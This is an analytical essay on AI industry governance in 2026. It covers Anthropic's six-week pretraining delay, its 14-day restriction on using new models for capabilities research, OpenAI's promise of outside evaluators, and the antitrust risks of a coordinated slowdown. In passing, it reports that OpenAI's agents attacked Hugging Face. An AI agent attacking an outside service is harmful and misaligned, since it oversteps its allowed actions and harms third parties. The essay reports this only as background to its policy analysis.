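Anthropic's next step was more expensive. On November 30 Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He wrote that Anthropic mainly needed the time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as its developers intend. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

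Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of the 93-day lead over the best Chinese model that Raschka calculated from public models. But the AI Futures Project (2026) estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days.

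These figures are compatible because Amodei was describing what Anthropic could lose from the delay, and the forecasters were estimating how much later dangerous AI would arrive. Anthropic's smaller-scale research and its rivals' work continue during the delay, so dangerous AI is postponed by only a small part of the six weeks, about 5% to 7% by the forecasters' estimate. The delay might still make Anthropic's own model safer, but it does little to slow the whole industry unless other companies copy it.

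Anthropic also adopted a smaller restriction as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei had proposed that the law require at least 60 days. He argues that even two weeks will stop a new model from immediately improving the next one and give human researchers longer to study it. Reece (2026), in *Today's AI safety posts*, agrees that this could be effective.

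No rival appears to have matched either measure by December 5. This isn't yet evidence that the example has failed, because five days is very little time to decide on an expensive delay, and a company might postpone a training run without announcing it. Anthropic was also not the first to hold back training. OpenAI had paused some of its training in August, more than three months before Anthropic announced this delay, though OpenAI was responding to specific security problems and Anthropic was taking a precaution.

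On the day Amodei announced the delay, OpenAI was promoting different ideas. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, called for shared safety standards and for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Reece thinks Amodei is more concerned with how fast AI advances, while Altman and Brockman are more concerned with how much smarter than people it gets. The two companies could easily support each other's aims, but a rule limiting how fast AI advances wouldn't necessarily limit how capable it eventually becomes.

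OpenAI has also tried to start a norm of its own. It published figures on its models' perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. These figures could give outsiders a rough way to follow the pace of progress. Mowshowitz called the release "an excellent sign". According to Reece, Altman and Brockman clearly want Anthropic to do the same.

The White House's attitude may help explain why more rivals have followed Anthropic in using outside evaluators than in delaying. ABC News listed pushback from President Trump among the obstacles to a coordinated slowdown, along with profits and competition from abroad. Two weeks later, Trump signed an Accord that supported outside evaluation but set no limit on speed. A company that brought in outside evaluators was therefore also pleasing the government, which probably wouldn't reward it for a delay.

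Amodei at least partly met Sacks's challenge, since no law required Anthropic to delay the model, but Sacks wasn't satisfied. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that Sacks called Amodei's November plan for legislation "regulatory capture" too. Acting first may persuade rivals or potential recruits that a company is sincere, but it won't persuade everyone who suspects its motives.

### Why antitrust law makes it safer to go first

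American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. If the leading AI companies agreed to improve their products more slowly, customers could argue that a cartel had denied them better products. A company that slows down on its own has made no such agreement, and is generally free to delay its products.

Amodei's plan fits this distinction closely. Anthropic committed to evaluators on its own, while he described some forms of coordination as "legally challenging" and in need of government support. He wanted an antitrust waiver from the US government. But according to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), AI companies also do business in Europe, where there is nobody to ask for one. Altman was less worried, and told reporters that OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before working on safety.

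Six days after the endorsements, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement, as the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). But the posts of September 12 contain no common schedule or limit.

The lawsuit, like any explanation of the endorsements, depends on whether the companies acted independently or coordinated privately. Companies would have a good defence if they reacted separately to the same frightening summer, or if they read a rival's essay and decided to copy it. The subscribers would have a much stronger case if they found that the leaders had privately arranged what to do. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that,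 at a staff meeting shortly before the essay, Altman discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival companies, but telling employees that he would like an agreement is very different from making one.

Going first also carries some legal risk. If a company announces that it will slow down provided its rivals do, and those rivals reply in public, a court might treat the exchange as a negotiation. An unconditional step is safer. Anthropic's delay doesn't depend on what OpenAI does, and any company can give evaluators access without asking its rivals.

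Felstead warned in November 2025 that fear of antitrust law may deter even legal cooperation. The September lawsuit also makes that warning more believable, because even a weak case is expensive and distracting to defend. A cautious lawyer might now tell a chief executive not to praise a rival's safety plan in public. Companies could still copy each other quietly, but outsiders would find it harder to see who had influenced whom.

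An antitrust exemption would let the companies negotiate, but they would still have to agree on whether to limit training time, capability or the use of AI in research. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reports that Altman took OpenAI's employees through three proposals that the industry had discussed, and predicts that the company will find it hard to get every frontier developer to agree.

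### How much was imitation?

Amodei probably did little to convince his rivals that AI was becoming dangerous. Hassabis and Altman had both raised the idea of slowing down earlier in the year, and OpenAI had already paused some training. Days before Amodei's essay, OpenAI published a long text supporting mandatory national safety requirements, according to the Associated Press. The accidents, the faster progress and the pressure from Congress affected all of these companies, so these shared pressures explain their concern better than Anthropic's example does.

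Amodei had more influence over when they spoke. Musk, Altman and Hassabis all referred to him or his essay. The essay gave them something specific to agree with, and once Musk and Altman had agreed, people would have noticed if Hassabis had said nothing.

The best evidence of copying is OpenAI's promise of evaluators with "employee-like access". Altman made the promise in Amodei's own words and credited him with the idea. OpenAI could have responded to the summer's events with more tests before release, a larger safety team or a public report on every accident. Its choice of remedy is therefore stronger evidence of copying than its decision to act, as in the Arthur Andersen case.

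But the idea could also have come from elsewhere. Apollo wrote on September 29 that it had spent the last couple of months preparing to become an embedded evaluator, so it had probably started well before the essay. METR had published an investigation of the Hugging Face incident in August, and OpenAI had worked with both organisations before. OpenAI might have given them more access that autumn even if Amodei had written nothing, though it probably wouldn't have promised employee-like access on the afternoon of September 12.

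After September 29, it is harder to tell whether rivals were imitating Anthropic or responding to the Accord. OpenAI's narrower programme fits the Accord's wording at least as well as it fits Anthropic's example. But the Accord doesn't explain why OpenAI recruited four specialist organisations six weeks before the deadline, while Google, Meta and SpaceXAI had apparently announced nothing similar.

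OpenAI may have responded differently because it had more to explain. Its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and its chief executive had made a specific promise that reporters could quote back to him. In the adoption game, this gave OpenAI a larger h than Google, which had endorsed a direction but promised nothing. There are too few companies to test this properly, but it would explain why one rival acted and two others only posted after seeing the same example on the same day.
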